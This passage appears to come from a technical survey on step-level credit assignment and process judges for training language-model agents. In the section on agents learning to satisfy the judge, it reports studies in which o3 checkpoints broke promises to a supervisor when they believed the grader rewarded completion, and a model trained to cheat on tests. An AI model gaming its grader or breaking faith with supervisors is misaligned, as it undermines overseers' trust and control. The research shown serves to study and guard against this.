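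*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that, if feedback equals the current advantage, COACH still converges when that feedback also changes the credit of earlier steps. Later advantages average zero under the current policy, whatever the agent does now, so applying a verdict to earlier steps as well makes no difference on average. Fixed labels lack this property. If TRIAGE's +0.5 for exploration also counted towards earlier steps, the agent would gain by prolonging its search.

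### Why the verdicts have to be refreshed

An advantage describes one policy, so it goes out of date as the agent improves. Suppose an early shopping agent usually picks the wrong colour. Opening a product with many colours leads to success 5% of the time, and opening one with a single colour leads to success 15% of the time. A correct verdict for this agent would discourage opening the product with many colours. Once the agent has learned to choose colours, opening that product might lead to success 80% of the time, but the old verdict would still discourage it.

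Verdicts based on a fixed policy, when used as credit for single steps, can teach the agent to choose the action that would be best if that policy took all the later steps. The resulting agent is normally better than the old policy, but to improve further it needs new verdicts or an outcome term strong enough to outweigh the old ones.

The bonus for a good action should also shrink as the agent learns to take it reliably. As the agent becomes certain to take an action, $V(s)$ approaches $Q(s,a)$, so the action's advantage approaches zero. A constant bonus does little harm to a choice between two actions once the agent strongly prefers one of them, because the bonus's expected gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better action. However, it keeps reinforcing whatever wording the agent happened to use, which adds noise.

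Judges such as TRIAGE's and DM-PRM's assess whether a step made progress, without reference to how the agent usually behaves, so their judgement of a step can stay the same throughout training. DM-PRM's normalisation partly makes up for this. In one ALFWorld run, the average score of all steps rose from 0.15 in the first iteration to 0.28 in the seventeenth, as the agent stopped looking around and making moves that had no effect. The score for visits to new places went from 0.48 to 0.45, so their lead over the average fell from 0.33 to 0.17. If the spread of the scores stayed the same, the credit for these visits roughly halved without any change in the judge.

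This adjustment compares a step with all the steps in its group, whereas an advantage compares it with the alternatives in the same state. If an agent has learned to search well everywhere except in one room, it gets less credit for searching that room because its steps elsewhere have raised the group's average.

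## How accurate and how well calibrated a step judgement must be

Every way of combining the two signals passes some of the judge's mistakes on to the agent. How many mistakes training can tolerate depends on the mixing weight, whether the mistakes are random, and how the method turns scores into credit.

### When a noisy label reduces the error

The previous section gave the change in mean squared error that step credit causes. With $d$ as a step's true advantage minus its outcome advantage, $c$ as the credit and $m$ as the mixing weight, the change is

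$$\mathbb{E}[(d-mc)^2]-\mathbb{E}[d^2]=m^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]-2m\,\mathbb{E}[cd].$$

The first term is the increase in error from adding any credit, and the second is the reduction from credit that tends to have the same sign as $d$. The error falls if $m$ lies between 0 and $2\,\mathbb{E}[cd]/\mathbb{E}[c^2]$, and most at the midpoint.

The covariance in *TRIAGE*'s version of this formula can be misleading. Giving every step the same bonus has zero covariance with $d$, but a small bonus still lowers the error if $d$ is positive on average.

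Suppose $d$ is +0.5 for half of the steps and −0.5 for the other half. A judge labels each step +1 or −1, and the label matches the sign of $d$ 80% of the time. Then $\mathbb{E}[c^2]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}[cd]=0.5\times(0.8-0.2)=0.3$. The best weight is 0.3, and any weight above 0.6 is worse than ignoring the labels. The table repeats the calculation for other judges.

| Accuracy of the labels | Best weight | Harmful above | Error removed at the best weight |
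|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 36% |
| 65% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1% |

A weight that works well with an accurate judge can increase the error with a less accurate one. At a weight of 0.3, the judge with 80% accuracy reduces the error by 36%, while the judge with 55% accuracy increases it by 24%. If a judge's accuracy is below 50%, no positive weight reduces the error.

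Overall accuracy is a poor guide when bad steps are rare. Suppose one step in ten is a mistake with $d=-0.45$, and the other nine have $d=+0.05$. A judge that never flags anything is right 90% of the time and corrects nothing. *TRIAGE* proves that the error-minimising credit for any label is the average of $d$ among the steps with that label. If a share $P$ of a judge's flags are right, the average for flagged steps is $0.05-0.5P$. The best penalty is therefore 0.40 at a precision of 90%, 0.17 at 44.5% (SeekJudge's precision on error steps), and zero at 10%.

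### Why a smaller error need not mean a better policy

The squared error includes differences that don't affect learning. Adding the same number to the estimate for every action in a state changes the error but not the expected gradient. Doubling a perfect advantage estimate creates a large error but leaves the direction of the update unchanged.

An average over all steps also gives little information about where the mistakes fall. Suppose the judge with 80% accuracy makes all its mistakes in one kind of situation, such as when an agent must return to a shelf for a second object. At a weight of 0.3, the mean squared error still drops from 0.25 to 0.16. But in the affected situations it rises from 0.25 to 0.64, and the labels favour the worse action by 0.6 every time. Training then teaches the worse action unless the outcome term favours the better one by more than 0.6.

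Random mistakes are much less dangerous than systematic ones. If the same judge erred at random, its labels would favour the better action by 0.36 on average, and repeated visits would make that preference clear. But a language model that reads nearly the same log twice will probably make the same mistake twice, so real judges' errors are likely to be closer to systematic than random. Zou and colleagues tested AREW with wrong critiques by reversing critiques at random, so their result is only weak evidence about systematic errors.

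Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, describe a scorer that seemed excellent but didn't help. They trained a planner to write reasoning that a second, frozen model turns into a program or an answer. A reward model scores the whole reasoning text from 0 to 1. On mathematics problems held out from its training, it scored sound reasoning above a deliberately damaged version in 99% of pairs.

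On programming tasks, the system averaged 52.3% when the planner's only reward was whether the final program passed its tests. Adding the quality score to that reward gave 51.6%. The score helped only when Han and colleagues multiplied it by the measured change in the frozen model's success rate when given the reasoning, which gave 54.9%. The paper reports no spread for these figures, and the 99% comes from mathematics, not code. Still, spotting planted errors is a different skill from recognising which reasoning will help the model that uses it.

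### Ranking, calibration and the zero point

Scores rank steps correctly if the better of two steps gets the higher score. They are calibrated if, for example, the correct answer is yes for 80% of the steps scored 0.8. They have the right zero point if the resulting credit is positive for actions better than the policy's average in that state and negative for worse ones. A judge's scores can have any one of these properties without the other two.

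Normalisation within a group removes part of the need for calibration. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same credits for a score $p$ as for $ap+b$, for any positive $a$. A judge can therefore be too generous or too confident without consequence, provided that the distortion is the same across the whole scale. An uneven distortion survives:

| Judge | Scores for a poor, a middling and a good step | Normalised credits |
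|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Too confident | 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Too generous | 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Squeezed at the top | 0.60, 0.95, 0.99 | −1.41, +0.59, +0.82 |

The last judge ranks all three steps correctly, but the middling step gets almost as much credit as the good one.

Normalisation also does not remove bias for or against particular kinds of step. In WebShop, for example, buying steps received low scores, so DM-PRM had to use separate baselines.

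Dividing by the standard deviation also discards useful information. Suppose a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of the steps in a group has a standard deviation of 0.2, then 80% of the variance in the credits reflects real differences. If that standard deviation is 0.05, only 20% does, but the credits are just as large. Without the division, the second group's credits would be half as large as the first's. DM-PRM's floor on the standard deviation applies only to groups whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.1.

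The zero point is the hardest property to get from a group of whole rollouts, because the group's mean reflects its average step rather than the average action in one state. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling four moves in every state of a puzzle. An exact solver gives +1 to a move it would choose, 0 to any other legal move and −1 to an illegal one. Each move's credit is its label minus the mean of the four labels. If three moves get +1 and one gets 0, the credits are +0.25 and −0.75. If all four get the same label, the state contributes nothing to the update. The credit for a good move therefore shrinks as the agent learns to make it reliably, as an advantage should.

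A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way, with no outcome reward, did much better than one trained with GRPO. It solved 28.4% of Sokoban puzzles compared with 12.2%, 80.6% of Sudoku puzzles compared with 29.0%, and 32.6% of Minesweeper boards compared with 4.2%. The labels may not account for the whole improvement, because Yuan and colleagues also continued each training game from one of the best-rated moves, so the agent saw more promising positions than it would have reached alone. They also didn't match total computation between the two methods.

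Even a perfect solver's labels may not fully rank steps. In Sokoban, the label 0 applies both to a move that slightly lengthens the solution and to a push that permanently traps a box in a corner.

### Judges that give nearly everything the same score

Han and colleagues also replaced their trained reward model with a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model prompted with the same scoring rubric. It gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. With this model, the system averaged 51.5% on programming tasks, slightly below the 52.3% from test results alone.

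Their explanation starts from the reward. Let $q$ be the frozen model's chance of success with a given piece of reasoning and $q_0$ its chance without any. If the judge gives every sample in a group the score $k$, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12 k\,(q-q_0)=\tfrac12(1+k)\,q-\tfrac12 k\,q_0 .$$

The last term is the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor in front of $q$ only changes the scale. The samples are therefore ranked exactly as they would be by success alone, without the judge.

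The same argument applies to steps. If every step in a group has the same score, subtracting the mean leaves each step with zero credit. Near-identical scores can be worse than identical ones. If 99 steps score 1.0 and one scores 0.9, also dividing by the standard deviation gives the lower-scoring step a credit of about −10. With DM-PRM's floor, its credit is about −1.

Yes-or-no labels vary most when about half the steps get a yes. When 98% of steps pass a question, such as whether an action is sensible, the variance of the labels is less than a tenth of that maximum. Equally good steps should get equal scores, so the judge isn't always at fault when nearly all steps pass late in training. But a question written for a weak agent may no longer separate a competent agent's better steps from its worse ones, and the designer then needs a more demanding question.

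### Policy shaping: a known reliability for each label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, built the reliability of feedback into the learning rule. They assumed that a trainer's "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability $C$, independently each time. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is the right choice is

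$$P=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}} .$$

The method multiplies this probability by the one that the agent learned from ordinary rewards, then rescales the products to add up to 1. For a choice between two actions, each label shifts the log-odds by $\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$. This shift is 1.39 for an 80% reliable label, 0.20 for a 55% reliable label, and zero for a 50% reliable label. About seven net labels from the 55% trainer therefore equal one from the 80% trainer. Because the 55% trainer is right only ten percentage points more often than wrong, it must give about seventy labels to produce seven net labels.

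The error calculation gave a similar result, with the best weight six times as large for the more reliable judge. Both results suggest setting the weight according to the judge's measured reliability. A designer could also set a separate weight for each kind of label, since a judge may be good at recognising repeated actions but bad at recognising useful exploration.

The independence assumption fits language models less well than people. If labels are independent and 80% reliable, ten favourable ones imply odds of about a million to one. But if a judge repeats the same verdict ten times for the same step, the odds are still only four to one. Policy shaping also treats a label as evidence about which action is best, not how much better it is, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

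### What benchmarks of step judges measure

ProcessBench, a widely used test for mathematics, asks a judge to find the first wrong step in a solution or to report that there is none. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compared many judges on it. These are some of the average F1 scores:

| Judge | Source of its training signal | F1 |
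|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | – | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Outcomes | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | – | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | Continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| The TIPS starting model, prompted | – | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion, on PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion, on *Math-Shepherd* labels | Continuations | 28.9 |

The score in the last row is low partly because the labels mean different things. Continuation labels can accept a wrong step that is still recoverable, while ProcessBench counts it as an error. Neither kind of label measures how much a step changes the chance of success, so even a perfect score on ProcessBench wouldn't show how useful a judge is for training.

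TIPS is the judge that Fan, Cong and colleagues trained. It writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts the outcome, but its reward depends only on the predicted outcome. The step labels improve anyway, because checking the steps helps the judge to get the outcome right. The paper gives a lower bound on how much the reasoning $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

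$D$ is the outcome and $R$ is what the network has extracted before it starts to reason. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $P_e$ is the judge's error rate on outcomes, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of an event with that probability. Suppose the outcome is a coin flip before any reasoning (1 bit) and the judge is wrong 10% of the time after reasoning, so $H_b(P_e)$ is 0.47 bits. If knowing every step label would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If it would leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't show that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

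The second case is closer to an agent's situation, where a rollout can recover from bad steps or fail after good ones. On AgentProcessBench, which covers agents that search and use tools, the same 4-billion-parameter judge found the first error in 43.7% of cases before training and 49.1% after. The two benchmarks use different measures, so the size of the drop from 85.2 means little, but a judge that is strong on mathematics can't be assumed to judge agents' steps well.

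Calibration needs a different test from accuracy. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that process reward models for mathematics tend to overestimate the chance that a partial solution will end correctly, especially when a weaker model has to finish it. A score can therefore be calibrated for one policy and too optimistic for another. *Hista and Numca* (2026) measures the absolute error of value estimates against large numbers of sampled continuations, and reports that PPO's critics for language models regularly collapse to a simplistic baseline that gives no informative guidance.

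Estimates with a small absolute error can still rank actions worse than estimates with a large one. In the shopping example, the two clicks have success rates of 30% and 20%. A critic that predicts 0.25 for both is off by only 0.05 on each but can't rank them, while a judge that gives 0.80 and 0.70 is off by 0.50 on each but ranks them correctly.

*QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a method's scores rank the actions in a given state in the same order as the $Q$-values of a strong reference policy. It compares 21 methods in four environments with six open models, and simple prompting consistently beats recent methods from the literature. This supports asking a general-purpose model a plain question, as DM-PRM does, rather than using more elaborate signals.

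*QVal* needs no training run, so it measures the quality of a signal separately from the engineering around it. The lack of a training run also limits what it can show, because the order of actions doesn't determine how well the credits are scaled. The choice of a strong reference policy matters too, because Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues would give a lower score to a judge that correctly steered the weaker agent away from the product with many colours in the earlier example.

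### Judges that know the outcome

Telling the judge how a rollout ended, as DM-PRM does, may improve its verdicts, but it can also lead the judge to mistake a lucky decision for a good one.

In Minesweeper, a player can choose well at every step and still lose. The solver that Yuan and colleagues use calculates each cell's risk from the visible numbers, without access to the hidden board. When no cell is safe, it labels the least risky one +1. A player that always follows the solver wins only 78.6% of games.

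Suppose the best available cell has a 20% risk of a mine and another has a 50% risk. A judge that sees the explosion might mark the better guess as a mistake one time in five. Over many boards, it would still rank the two correctly, approving the first 80% of the time and the second 50%. But each verdict would depend partly on luck, which step judgements are supposed to remove.

If the step scores only copy the outcome, the credit repeats the outcome advantage and adds no information about individual steps. Partial copying also weakens the step signal when the method normalises its scores. If the outcome explains half of the variance in a group's scores, the part that distinguishes steps shrinks to about 71% of the size it would otherwise have.

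A simple way to measure how much the result influences step scores is to score the same log with the true result, with no result and with the result reversed. Scores for early steps should change only if the result provides evidence about the decision itself.

### When the agent learns to satisfy the judge

If the judge's accuracy is measured before training, it describes only the untrained agent's steps. Training then favours the steps the judge rates highly, including those it overrates. If a step's true quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then among steps picked for their high scores, on average half of the score's excess over the mean is error. As the agent repeats such steps, $\mathbb{E}[cd]$ falls, and a weight that was safe at the start can become harmful.

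This can happen without the agent understanding it. When DM-PRM's simple rule replaced the judge, for instance, the agent drifted into looking around because the rule happened to count that as good. A more capable model might also infer what its grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run without safety training. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, they fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. They then gave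 both copies tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, though by different amounts. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

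These experiments involve no step judge, and o3 is a much stronger model than the agents in the studies of step credit. They show that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but they don't test whether step judgements make it worse. Step judgements might still do so, because a judge that applies one written standard at every step gives the agent many more chances to learn that standard than a single verdict at the end does.

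One precaution is to keep the agent's account of its actions out of the judge's input. DM-PRM's judge receives actions and the environment's responses, and the solver in the puzzle experiments scores only the move. An agent can't raise its score from either with persuasive reasoning, although it can still choose actions that merely look productive. Another precaution is to repeat the audit during training on fresh rollouts. *TRIAGE*'s audit took its ALFWorld and WebShop rollouts from GRPO runs, so it can't show what an agent learns from the judge.

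### What a log can't reveal

Some questions about credit can't be answered from the log alone, however good the judge is. Zhang proves that a text history, an action and an outcome are sometimes not enough to determine whether the action helped or hurt.

Here is a concrete version of the proof. A server is in mode 0 or mode 1, each half the time. The agent sees the mode in a screenshot that the text log omits, and it always sends the command with the matching number. Every logged attempt succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this log:

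| | Command 0 works in | Command 1 works in | Effect of choosing command 1 over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Mode 0 only | Both modes | +50 percentage points |
| Second world | Both modes | Mode 1 only | −50 percentage points |

More rollouts of the same kind would not help, because the agent never tries the command that doesn't match. A judge that already knew the commands could still answer correctly, but it would be relying on background knowledge rather than evidence in the log.

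The result is less damaging for agents that read only text. If the log contains everything in the agent's prompt, the choice of action can't depend on anything hidden from the judge, apart from the randomness of sampling. It is then fair to compare outcomes after different actions with the same prompt, provided the agent tries each action often enough. The problem returns when the judge gets less information than the agent had, such as only a few steps of the log or a text summary of screenshots.

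Restoring the state removes the ambiguity. Zhang shows that running the actual action and an alternative from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them, if everything after the action follows the same rules in both branches. Feeding the old text back into a model may not restore the state exactly, and it doesn't restore the environment at all. Zhang therefore recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much their results vary.

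The survey proposes a short form, the CA-ID Card, for published claims. Authors would state the unit they assign credit to, the alternative they compare it with, the information that defines the state, and whether they reran the action or only modelled it. They would also give the policy that continues each branch, the uncertainty of the estimate, and the point where the credit enters training. The card pairs these statements with checks that could prove the claim wrong. For judges, the minimum check is calibration against continuations or interventions.

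Such a check needn't measure any single step precisely. A researcher could sample steps from the current agent and, as in PROVER, run eight continuations from just before and just after each one. Each estimate of $d$ is very noisy, with an error of about 0.5 in the units of the first example if success rates are near 25% and 30%. But this noise is unrelated to the judge's label, so the average of $c$ times the estimate still approaches $\mathbb{E}[cd]$ over many steps. For the judge with 80% accuracy, 100 steps and 1,600 continuations would give 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.065. For the judge with 55% accuracy, distinguishing the true value of 0.05 from zero would take about 800 steps and 13,000 continuations.
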